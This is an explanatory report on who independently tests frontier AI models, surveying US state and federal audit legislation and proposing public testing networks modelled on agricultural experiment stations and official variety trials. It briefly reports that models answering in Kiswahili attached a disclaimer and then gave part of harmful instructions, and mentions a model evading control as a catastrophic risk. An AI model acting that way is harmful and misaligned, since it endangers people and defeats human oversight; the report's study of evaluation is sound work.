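# Public testing networks as independent evaluators of frontier AI models

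## Who tests frontier AI models today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, translate, answer questions about law or medicine and, when connected to the right tools, work through long tasks on a computer. The company that trains and releases such a model is its developer. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), counts roughly five frontier developers.

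Definitions of a frontier model differ. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include every general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, sets it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training, including any later training that adjusts the finished model. A model that crosses this threshold stays above it permanently, but Brundage and colleagues stop counting it as a frontier model once it falls more than a year behind the best. A test that takes a year to produce results may therefore describe a model that is no longer at the frontier by their definition.

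An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. The procedure is similar in every case. Evaluators write or collect tasks, run the model on them through a harness (the prompts, tools and software that connect the model to the test), and score the answers. They then have to decide what the scores mean, which is much of the difficulty.

AfroBench tests capability by measuring how well language models handle tasks in 64 African languages. Many of these tasks are adapted from English datasets, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a low score ambiguous, because the model may be weak in the language or the task may have lost something when it was adapted.

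In July 2025, several AI institutes (national government bodies that evaluate advanced AI) jointly tested the risks of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Kenya's institute built tasks around fraud, phishing and impersonation, where a more skilled agent could be more useful to a criminal. Software did part of the scoring, and it was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An earlier exercise by the same group of institutes shows why people who speak the language still have to read the answers. In Kiswahili, models sometimes attached a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway, so a scorer that looked only for the disclaimer would have recorded a refusal.

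### The kinds of evaluator

Developers test their own models. They choose and pay for the tests, have access to every version of the model, and decide how much to publish. No outsider can match that access. But the published results are hard for readers to judge. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They also accept that companies have good reasons to keep many of the details confidential, so they do not expect more disclosure to solve the problem by itself.

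A developer can also bring in a private evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this arrangement, in which the company either agrees to an outside assessment or commissions and pays for one. According to Brundage and colleagues, the contract is typically a one-off whose wording the public rarely sees, and the developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that some evaluators received limited details about the model and very little time.

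*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more private auditing, but its co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two private evaluators that might do the work. Their involvement also makes the paper's criticism of the contracts more credible, because such evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access. The paper also ranks assessments on four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditors have to take on trust. The best current assessments reach only the lowest level. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as out of reach as of January 2026.

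SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House published these voluntary commitments on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline in them for the auditors to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised in September to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories.

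AI institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) differ from other evaluators in that governments fund them. They can choose their own tests and publish under their own names, as they did with the joint exercises. Their weak point is access, which in the United States formally depends on the developer's consent. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have had CAISI work from "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". The federal testing framework is also voluntary, and the Trump administration has declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

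An institute can also take part in a joint exercise without testing any models itself. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of three such exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025, and noted what each of the ten member institutes did. The lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. In the second, Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people who labelled the answers. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises. Kenya and Canada translated and labelled material and wrote up results for their languages. Neither has a documented model run in any of the three exercises, and the records don't show whether this was Canada's choice.

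Most outside testing needs no invitation from the AI companies. University groups and others use the same product as any customer, choose their own questions and publish what they like. They pay for access themselves or use free credits from the companies. This limits how deeply and how early they can test. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined had documented access to a proprietary model before its release, or to its inner workings, so their evidence came after the decision to release.

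The newest kind of evaluator is the licensed verifier, a private body that a government approves to assess AI systems. US bills call it an independent verification organization. California has written detailed rules for it, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) settles some of the questions above and leaves others open:

- A would-be verifier submits the benchmarks and methods that it proposes to use, so the choice of tests begins with the verifier.
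- The company under assessment may pay the verifier at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.
- No clause gives the verifier a right of access to a model. It gets what the company agrees to provide.
- The verifier must report every year to a state agency and the legislature, but on its methods, governance and funding. Nothing obliges it to publish what it found out about any particular model.

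### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have taken up the idea of licensed verifiers faster than anyone has set them up. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the state measures in October 2026, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes where legislation in Congress stood on 4 December.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo outside assessment? | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
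| California SB 813 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No | Verifiers that a state agency designates |
| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | No | Auditors, who must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No | Up to five verifiers, in a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Outside auditors, with no licensing body |
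| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | No | Nobody yet; a state commission studies whether verifiers would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, pending since December 2025 | No | Verifiers with a licence from the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposal in Congress | Yes | Private verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Yes, with federal approval before release | Private verifiers |
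| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Yes, before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Of the states discussed here, only Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit. The older frontier laws in California and New York have no such requirement, according to the law firm Cooley in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois auditor must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that much of the Illinois act follows the other two laws, requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

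*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as relatively modest. The auditor verifies that the developer has complied with its own published safety framework, but does not evaluate what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The only audit that any of these state laws requires could therefore, in principle, be done without running a model. Some companies' frameworks also contain promises as loose as "we may also solicit external expert input", which leave an auditor little to verify. The Center still welcomes the law as a way to encourage auditing expertise and methods, and it may well be right.

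Unlike Illinois, which imposes a duty, California and Connecticut offer incentives. California's SB 813 expressly allows developers to operate without a verifier, and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to decide who qualifies. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that the developer was audited to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut likewise gives verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

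A verifier in California cannot earn more by passing a client, but the arrangement is still weak because the client chooses the verifier and can choose another one next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for auditors to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The companion law, AB 1405, may help a little, since CIO Dive reports that its register comes with standards of independence, transparency and integrity. Ohio's bill would instead let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence or lets its methods go out of date. It would also let each verifier choose which risks it assesses.

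Draft legislation in Congress has changed every few months. The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required more of auditors than Illinois does. Licensed verifiers would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, through such routes as weapons development or a model that evades control. It is hard to see how a benchmark could determine whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk.

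A formal bill followed, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would have required the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The public would have learned little from these assessments because the bill exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, which Targeted News Service carried. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

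That revised FRONTIER Act is one of three proposals that Hashim and colleagues take seriously, alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None is law yet. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. FRONTIER is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR amounts to a licensing system for models. SAFE, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would require models to meet government standards. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is longer than a model stays at the frontier under Brundage and colleagues' definition.

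The proposals also split on whether the government should do the testing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility. The Institute for Security and Technology leans towards government testing for now, because with about five companies to examine, it could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But the Institute also warns that one plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations before release would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

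California's statute includes an "academic institution" in its definition of an AI auditor, so a university that met the criteria could apply to become a designated verifier. Universities are therefore an option beyond the two in the argument, the federal government and private firms.

### What makes an evaluation independent

Most people in this debate call an evaluation independent if the evaluator does not work for the developer. Adan and colleagues define independence more strictly, with three conditions. First, evaluators must be free to judge and publish, so neither the developer nor anyone who supplies money, computers or model access controls the questions, the methods or the release of the findings. Second, evaluators must be able to run and repeat tests. Third, they need an institution that lasts long enough to keep assessing models as they change.

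An evaluator can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. For example, an evaluator that is free to publish may depend on computing credits that expire, and one with plenty of its own hardware may have signed away the right to report what it finds.

The evidence for treating all three as necessary comes from twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three researchers separately coded who controlled each evaluation's design and who controlled its resources, then discussed their disagreements. Projects that African teams designed were at most partially independent when outsiders controlled the computers or the access to models. Only two projects, Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda and South Africa's SAfriSenti, were highly independent, and in both the African team controlled the design and the resources.

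Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence, and that twelve cases are too few for a statistical result. SAfriSenti had no outside funding and relied on university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. One of Sunbird's studies took about 20 hours on a specialised chip. Groups can therefore control their own tests at low cost if the tests are small, but these projects don't show whether testing a frontier model that works for hours with software tools would also be affordable.

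Continuity is poor throughout. All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, used computing from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application. Kenya's AI institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing. Canada's part in the joint exercises suggests that money is only part of the explanation.

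Existing evaluators fall short of these conditions in different ways. A developer has the resources to test its models and to keep testing them, but it is judging its own product. A private evaluator forms its own judgement, but it works under a contract that the developer largely shapes. Licensed verifiers under California's rules would use their own methods but depend on the developer for access and, in most cases, presumably for income. An AI institute that leads joint exercises comes closest to meeting the conditions, at least while its government continues to fund it and does not object to what it publishes.

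Public testing stations would be another kind of evaluator. They would form a network of publicly funded sites in many places that test frontier models by shared methods. Nobody has built such a network for AI. The United States has one for crops, in its state agricultural experiment stations and in the official variety trials, where public universities grow competing companies' seed side by side and publish the results. Could similar stations judge AI models and publish freely, run and repeat their own tests, and still be operating when the next model is released?

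## How experiment stations and official variety trials work

State governments founded the first American experiment stations in the 1870s, mainly so that farmers could find out what was in the fertilizer they bought. Factory-made fertilizer could raise yields sharply, but farmers couldn't tell good fertilizer from bad by looking at it, and they had already paid by the time the crop showed the difference. In 1876, dealers in North Carolina sold 108 brands. One popular brand was 60% sand. Georgia had condemned some others, so the sellers shipped them to North Carolina, as Schaub recounts in *North Carolina Agricultural Experiment Station* (1955).

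Seed was also easy to fake. Albert Ledoux, the North Carolina station's first chemist, reported that factories in Prague and Hamburg ground up quartz, sieved it and dyed it to look like clover seed. Even an expert could miss the quartz when it made up a quarter of a sample.

Connecticut opened the first state station in 1875, with $2,800 from the legislature for two years and $1,000 from a magazine editor, according to the Connecticut Board of Agriculture's *Handbook of Connecticut Agriculture*. The chemist Wilbur Atwater had campaigned for it since 1873. He won over almost everyone except the farmers, who showed little interest, according to the New Haven Preservation Trust's *Connecticut Agriculture Experiment Station*. In North Carolina, farmers did much of the campaigning themselves through the Grange, a farmers' organisation with 17,000 members in the state.

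The Connecticut station took samples from dealers' stocks or bought them on the open market, so it tested what farmers were getting rather than a specimen the manufacturer had picked. By about 1900, state law required it to analyse at least one sample of every fertilizer brand each year and to send its bulletins to every post office in the state. The station published its results and prosecuted nobody. Its founders believed that publication was the best deterrent to fraud, and the Connecticut Board of Agriculture credited it with practically driving fraudulent fertilizer out of the state. The Board was a state body praising a state institution, but its claim is plausible because few people would knowingly buy fraudulent fertilizer.

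Ledoux started work in North Carolina in April 1877 and by June had published analyses of 23 of the 29 brands then on sale. His analyses can't have caused the fall from 108 brands, because he had published nothing before then. Several manufacturers were pleased, since they no longer had to compete with cheats.

Only one company, Poppleine of Baltimore, complained seriously. Ledoux calculated a fertilizer's value from its phosphoric acid, potash and ammonia. Poppleine's fertilizer had no ammonia, so he assigned it a low value. The company argued that he should also have counted silica, as Pennsylvania and Delaware did. More chemical analysis could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what to measure. A developer that disliked its score on an AI benchmark could make the same complaint. Poppleine agreed to supply four tons for a field test under Ledoux's supervision,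 and in 1879 farmers around Chapel Hill compared it with other fertilizers on several soils and crops. The results were inconclusive, though the fertilizers with ammonia usually did better. Ledoux published the details and let farmers decide.

### The Hatch Act

Fourteen states had founded stations by 1887, according to Benedict and Morrison's *History of the Hatch Act of 1887*. The Hatch Act extended the idea to the whole country that year by offering each state $15,000 a year for a station, nearly twice what Connecticut was then spending on its own station. The act was named after William Hatch of Missouri, who chaired the House agriculture committee. The stations would normally belong to the land-grant colleges, which the states had founded under an 1862 law with the proceeds of federal land.

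The act was more about research than about fraud. Its original text, which Mississippi State University Extension reprints in *Hatch Act of 1887*, lists subjects such as plant and animal diseases, soils, crop rotation, the digestibility of cattle feed and the effects of different manures. Stations were to choose work that suited the "varying conditions and needs" of their own states. The federal Commissioner of Agriculture would supply forms for recording results, point out important questions and give advice, to keep methods and results reasonably uniform. The text gives the Commissioner no power to order a station to run a particular experiment.

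Every station had to publish a bulletin or progress report at least once every three months and send a copy to each newspaper in its state. Stations also sent copies to farmers who asked for them, as far as their means allowed, and the post carried the publications free of charge. Congress kept the right to amend, suspend or repeal the act at any time.

Lawrence notes in *Celebrating the Hatch Act and Agricultural Experiment Stations* that all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories now have stations. The stations still receive federal money every year, now under a formula that requires states to match it. A sister organisation, the Cooperative Extension Service, brings research to farmers through offices in most of the country's roughly 3,000 counties, according to Croft (2022) in *The U.S. Land-Grant University System*.

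### Why farmers needed help to judge seed

The Hatch Act doesn't mention comparing different companies' seed, work that in Iowa grew out of dissatisfaction with corn shows. Farmers entered their ten best ears, and judges rated them on looks, believing that handsome corn also yielded best. Appearance was, in effect, their benchmark for yield. Henry A. Wallace, who later became US Secretary of Agriculture and then Vice President, tested it at 16 by comparing prize-winning corn with plainer corn. He found no relationship between appearance and yield, according to Iowa PBS's *Henry A. Wallace*.

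In 1920 Wallace persuaded an Iowa State agronomist, H. D. Hughes, to set up a yield test instead. The Iowa Corn and Small Grain Growers' Association announced the test in *Corn Yield Contest, 1920* (1920), which proposed planting many samples side by side in each section of the state, with the same soil and cultivation, so that any difference in yield would come from the seed.

Virginia Cooperative Extension points out that a farmer who remembers that a variety "performed well for me last year" has one observation and nothing to compare it with. The weather, the field or the planting date could explain the result just as well. In 2025, average yields at Ohio's corn test sites ranged from 153 bushels an acre at Hoytville to 301 at Upper Sandusky. The best and worst hybrids (varieties bred by crossing different parent lines) at a single site usually differ by only 20 to 30%, so a poor hybrid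 in a good field can easily yield more than a good hybrid in a poor field.

Farmers typically lack the resources to run proper trials themselves, according to Auburn University's *Variety Testing Program*. Iowa State University Extension warns in *Choosing corn hybrid or soybean variety* (2019) that other yield data may leave out rival brands and often come from a single test of each variety. In Oregon, at least five universities, seven companies and the US Department of Agriculture hold rights to wheat and barley varieties that might suit the state. Where no public programme compares them, farmers have chosen what to plant based on marketing, according to Oregon State University Extension.

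### A trial from entry to publication

An official variety trial starts with a call for entries. Each year Ohio State University invites companies that sell corn hybrids in the state to take part, and each company chooses which hybrids to submit. Minyo, Lowe and Ortez's *2025 Ohio Corn Performance Test* (2025) describes the full procedure. In 2025 a company paid a fee for each entry and could enter as many hybrids as it liked, but it had to enter each one at every site in a region, so it could not choose only the fields that suited its seed. The organisers separated early hybrids from later ones using the companies' own maturity figures.

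Iowa works similarly. For 2026, Iowa Crop Performance Tests' *ICPT Corn* sets a fee of $600 per entry, with applications and payment due by 1 March and seed by 16 March. The state has three districts with five sites each, and every site grows each entry in four plots, so one hybrid in one district occupies 20 plots.

The organisers also need fields. In the early years of the Iowa test, they took a train to the county seat and then drove a horse and buggy over muddy roads until they found a suitable field, according to Iowa State University's *Yield tests prepare for 100th year of helping farmers decide what seeds*. Ohio used ten corn sites in 2025, three on university farms and seven on working farms. On most of the working farms, the farmer chooses the tillage, fertilizer and weed control, and the researchers plant, monitor and harvest, according to *Seeds of change* (Ehmke, 2026). In Mississippi,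 the committees that oversee the choice of sites include both industry representatives and university specialists, Mississippi State University Extension reports.

Even a carefully chosen field has wet corners and richer patches. At each Ohio site, the researchers therefore use a randomised complete block design, in which they divide the land into three blocks and plant every hybrid once in each block, in random order. Random order stops anyone from giving a favoured hybrid the best soil, and repetition makes the result less likely to depend on one unusually good plot. The plots are small, with four rows about 25 feet long, so 50 of them fit into roughly a third of an acre. This helps keep the soil within a block fairly even.

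Within a site, every plot gets the same treatment, except that companies choose how densely to plant their own hybrids. A research combine harvests only the middle two rows of each plot, because the outer rows compete with the neighbouring hybrid for light and water. The machine weighs the grain and measures its moisture. The researchers then convert all yields to 15.5% moisture, so that hybrids don't score better just because their grain is wetter and therefore heavier. They also count broken stalks, because broken plants are hard to harvest.

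The analysis averages each hybrid's plots and works out how large a gap has to be before it means anything. Ohio publishes this threshold as the least significant difference, or LSD. If two hybrids were really equal, a gap of that size or more would turn up by chance about one time in ten. For a single site, the usual formula is

LSD = t × √(2s² / r)

where s is the typical variation between plots that neither the hybrid nor the block explains, r is the number of repetitions, and t is a constant of about 1.7 for this one-in-ten standard. Suppose s is 14 bushels an acre. With Ohio's three repetitions, the LSD is then about 19 bushels. Iowa's four would bring it down to between 16 and 17.

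The LSD is meant for comparing two particular hybrids, and it becomes less reliable when a reader scans a long table for the best ones. A trial of 50 hybrids contains 1,225 pairs, and even if all 50 hybrids were equally good, about 120 pairs would differ by more than the LSD. Part of the top hybrid's lead in one table may be luck, so Minyo and colleagues advise farmers to look for a hybrid that does well across several places and years.

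That advice has become harder to follow. Laura Lindsey, who runs Ohio's soybean and wheat trials, told Ehmke that companies now replace corn and soybean varieties so quickly that the Ohio researchers often can't test one for more than a year. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with models.

Publication comes next and can be very fast. The Iowa Crop Performance Tests put their results online within 48 hours of harvest, although the crop takes about five months to grow. The published table names the company and the hybrid. Iowa Crop Performance Tests' *ICPT Corn* (2025) reports that a NuTech/G2 hybrid yielded 240 bushels an acre at Sheldon, in north-western Iowa, in 2025. A hybrid with no engineered traits from Prairie Hybrid Seeds yielded 231, beating a Pioneer hybrid that yielded 212. Wallace founded Pioneer, which became the largest seed producer in the world. These yields come from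 only one field in one year, but Pioneer could not prevent the result from being published.

### What a published result means

The Ohio report states that publishing results implies no endorsement by the university. It lists hybrids alphabetically by brand instead of ranking them, and the university sets no minimum yield that a hybrid must reach.

Like most US variety trials, Ohio's is voluntary, so a farmer can't tell whether a missing hybrid is bad or its maker just decided not to enter. This makes the trial weaker than the Connecticut fertilizer law, which covered every brand on sale. California's scheme for licensed AI verifiers is also voluntary for developers. Some variety trials elsewhere have closed, partly because too few companies entered.

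Because the companies supply the seed, they also influence what the trial measures. Most seed now arrives coated with an insecticide or fungicide the company chose. Lindsey told Ehmke that the trial tests the whole package and is "not a true genetic comparison." The published report lists each treatment so farmers can account for it. An AI score likewise reflects both the model and its harness, so readers need to know which harness was used.

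The differences that remain are large. A gap of 20 to 30% between the best and worst varieties is 50 to 75 bushels when the average yield is 250. A farmer gains less than that by reading the results, because a hybrid picked blindly would be middling on average. The likely gain from choosing the winner is nearer half the gap, and part of that is luck. Farmers may also have avoided the worst hybrids anyway, using what they already know about seed.

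### Do farmers use the results, and do they gain?

Small yield improvements add up across a widely grown crop. In *State Crop Hybrid/Variety Trials* (2016), Lauer calculated that one more bushel from each of 90 million acres of corn would earn US farmers an extra $180 million to $450 million a year, depending on the price. This figure is acreage multiplied by price, not a measured effect of the trials. The trials would produce that gain only if farmers read the results and bought different seed because of them.

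A 1989 survey of Nebraska farmers gives some idea of whether they pay attention to experiment stations. For *Farmers' Perceptions of Experiment Station Research, Demonstrations, and On-Farm Research in Agronomy*, Rzewnicki wrote to a random sample of 750 farms and got usable answers from a third. Of these, 92% agreed that recommendations based on station research were useful. The question was about station research in general, not just variety trials, and farmers who valued the research may have been more likely to reply.

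When the farmers compared station trials with less rigorous demonstration plots, 54% found the demonstrations more useful and only 21% the trials. Demonstrations look more like a farm because they use larger plots and ordinary farm machinery, but they are worse at showing which variety is better because they lack randomisation and repetition. Most of the farmers who cared about distance also wanted a demonstration within 30 miles of home, even if the soil further away was similar. Ohio's trials may be more persuasive because they use working farms, and they keep the random layout.

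*The Results of Soybean 2010* (Hobson, 2011) examined three surveys of Michigan soybean growers and found that their sources of agronomic information included seed and chemical suppliers as well as growers' meetings. Public trial results therefore compete with sales advice, though salespeople may show customers the results if their own hybrid did well. According to Auburn University, plant breeders also typically put new lines through independent trials before deciding whether to release them.

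South Africa's Agricultural Research Council estimated the value of its national summer grain trials from 1977 to 2012. It concluded that reliable information about varieties raised farmers' yields and profits at little or no extra cost. The council had a stake in finding that its trials were valuable, and it acknowledged that breeding, fertilizer and better farming methods had also raised output over those years. The basic argument is still strong, because if two bags of seed cost about the same, a farmer who learns which one suits the local conditions can gain without spending more.

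Wallace entered his own hybrid corn in the Iowa test from 1921. His hybrids failed to beat the best traditional varieties for three years before one won the gold medal in 1924, so the organisers do not seem to have favoured him, even though he had suggested the test. He founded his seed company in 1926. Hybrid seed was much more expensive than traditional seed, but hybrids in the Iowa test yielded about 9% more on average from 1926 to 1933, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (Sutch, 2008).

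That advantage was real, but for most farmers it was too small to pay for the seed. An ordinary Iowa farmer could expect less than four extra bushels an acre, and a very good one perhaps six. Hybrid seed cost about $3 for each acre planted, and in the early 1930s corn sold for as little as 32 cents a bushel, so a farmer paying full price for seed needed roughly nine extra bushels an acre to break even. The trial had measured yield correctly, but farmers also had to consider seed and corn prices when deciding whether to buy.

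Wallace became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and kept a financial interest in his company. In 1936 his department's yearbook, which members of Congress distributed widely to farmers, carried a headline based on the Iowa tests that promised yields up to 35% higher. Hybrids did do far better than traditional corn in that year's drought, demand soared, and hybrids kept improving afterwards. But the headline was exaggerated, and Sutch could show this seventy years later because the station had published its yields year by year.

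## What a public testing network for AI would be

A public testing network for AI would be a group of testing stations with five features:

- Public money pays for most of the staff and computers, so a station does not have to win business from developers to stay open. It may still charge an entry fee, as the Iowa and Ohio trials do.
- The network has several sites, each with people who run models themselves.
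- Each station chooses some of its own tests and can publish the results without asking the centre.
- For the rest, every station follows a shared protocol, with the same tasks, the same harness and at least one check (a reference model that every site tests, so that results can be linked).
- The network publishes how each named model performed and how the stations tested it. It holds back only the questions still in use, because a developer could train a model on them.

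American agriculture has all five, though no single programme has them all. The Hatch Act let stations choose work that suited their own states, and the variety trials provide the common method and the published tables.

Stations would have to divide their staff time between the shared protocol and questions they choose themselves. Suppose ten stations each spend half their time on a common set of software tasks and half on their own questions. One might test advice about its state's pesticide rules, and another might test legal questions in Spanish. Spending more time on such questions would leave less for the common tasks, whose results readers can compare across the network.

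### Taking the features away one at a time

A network with only one site would be an AI institute, and one with several sites but no local authority would be an institute with branch offices. The branches could test more models than headquarters could alone, but if headquarters picked a poor benchmark, every branch would use it.

Without public money, someone else has to pay the testers or they have to work for nothing. Licensed verifiers charge the companies they assess. Volunteers usually publish their results, and many also share their code and questions. But nobody can require a volunteer to test the next model, or to rerun an earlier test when the developer changes something.

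Without a shared protocol, the stations become a shared computing facility. One example is the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models. Two teams could test the same model on its machines but get scores that can't be compared because they used different tasks or harnesses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act*, a bill from April 2026, separates the two functions by placing CAISI under standards and testing and the Resource under research infrastructure.

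A network that keeps its results private is a service for companies. It can still do some good, because a company may fix the faults that testers find, but buyers learn only what the company chooses to show them.

### Networks that exist or nearly did

The closest existing network tests farm technology. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) launched the National Proving Grounds Network for AgTech on 7 April. The network covers new tools, including digital and AI-driven products, and its main testing partners are land-grant universities. A company submits a product, the organisers check that it is ready, and researchers test it in the field using a standard method. USDA certifies the results, which farmers will see through online dashboards and at field days.

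The first tests are on weed control. Extension specialists rate the weeds by eye, as they always have, while AI software uses images to estimate how much ground the weeds cover before and after treatment. In these early stages the human ratings are the benchmark for the software, which is a sensible precaution because the software is itself AI.

The network is small so far. Grand Farm, a North Dakota organisation that tests agricultural technology, manages the network, recruits the companies and runs the first site. The network grew out of an agreement between Grand Farm, North Dakota State University and USDA, for which Congress has provided $11 million, according to the Office of Senator John Hoeven (2026). Only $2 million of this is tied to the new programme office.

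Two parts of the design would cause trouble in an AI network. The first is that companies can test unreleased products under a nondisclosure agreement and get help improving them. That is reasonable for a prototype, provided the version later sold gets a public test. The second is that USDA wants the network to speed up the adoption of new technology. If half the products turned out to be useless, reporting that honestly would slow adoption.

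The University of Illinois, a land-grant university, tests frontier models directly. It leads a consortium that scores chatbots on farm questions drawn from extension publications (Center for Digital Agriculture, *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, 2026). A language model wrote more than 84,000 questions with answers, and software discarded the unsuitable ones. Farming experts reviewed 951 of the rest and kept 416. Three language models grade the chatbots' answers against the experts' versions.

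According to AI AgriBench's *AI-AgriBench*, organisations that want to appear on the public leaderboard request the questions, run their own systems and email back the answers. This is like a seed company harvesting its own plots and sending the weights to the university. It is a serious weakness because an unscrupulous entrant could have an agronomist improve the answers before submitting them.

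The first version is also too easy. Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy and more than half scored above 90%, so the test does little to distinguish among the best. It doesn't yet cover the choice of seed, which is what official variety trials are for.

Bayer, John Deere, Microsoft and the Extension Foundation are founding members of the consortium, and USDA and the Gates Foundation support it. The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation* reports that the foundation's own chatbot came sixth of 27. The graders did not know which chatbot had written which answer, and the sixth-place result gives little sign of favouritism.

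Europe has far more money and many more sites. The European Commission and member states fund four testing facilities, for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. Each has a budget of €40–60 million, and together they have sites in 16 EU countries. The farming facility has 34 partners in nine countries. Its €30 million from the EU covers five years from January 2023, so the European Commission will soon have to decide what to do when that funding ends.

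These facilities serve the companies that use them. According to agrifoodTEF's *Turn your agri-food innovation into market-ready solutions*, experts design a test plan around each client's product and goals. The client then gets a report to show to customers and investors. Two companies with rival products could therefore both get flattering reports that don't measure the products in the same way.

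Article 84 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one testing support structure, which also gives regulators independent technical advice when they ask for it. This structure would be independent of the client, but it advises officials rather than buyers.

A testing network was also planned for American hospitals, but the laboratories were scrapped. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposed a public-private partnership that would test medical AI and share the reports widely. The Coalition for Health AI, whose leaders made the proposal, planned about 30 laboratories around the country. In October 2024, some 80 people from its member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be and who would pay. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, was meanwhile promising two working laboratories by the end of the year, according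 to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

The coalition dropped the plan early in 2025. Anderson now calls the plan a mistake, because doctors and nurses cared less about tests before purchase than about monitoring the tools they already had. In October 2025 two senior health officials in the Trump administration attacked the coalition as a would-be regulator and ruled out public money for such laboratories. Their attack came too late to have ended the plan, but Republican lawmakers had objected in 2024 to the coalition's links with large technology companies.

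### Proposals in Congress and elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published a direct proposal for AI experiment stations. The existing proposals each take up part of the idea.

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* would set up testbeds, which it defines as facilities for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses CAISI, would run them with the Department of Energy. The testbeds would cover only AI that federal agencies use, and would aim to develop ways of measuring AI rather than publish verdicts on products.

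If officials used all the time allowed for each step, they would finish the strategy about 21 months after the act became law. That would leave only about three months before the testbeds that follow the strategy are due, at 24 months. The timetable may not matter, since AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction in May 2025.

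A later U.S. Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), comes closer to a network for frontier models. It would link NIST, the national laboratories and outside partners in a seven-year testing programme, and developers could volunteer their models. Officials would have to design tests that need high, medium and low amounts of computing where practicable, which would suit a network whose stations had unequal budgets.

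But the bill would let each company decide which of the material it supplies is confidential. Officials could publish aggregated information with the names removed. If companies managed to apply that rule to their scores, the published results would resemble an Iowa yield table without the names of the hybrids, which a farmer could not use to choose seed.

Other proposals borrow the land-grant system's teaching rather than its testing. Frazier (2025), in *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?*, wants public universities to send AI advisers to small businesses, as the 1914 Smith-Lever Act had them do for farmers. The advisers would teach owners how to judge AI products and recognise exaggerated claims. The Hatch Act had funded agricultural experiments for 27 years by 1914, so the farm advisers had results to pass on. Frazier's advisers would have university research, but probably little that compared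 the products owners were currently choosing between.

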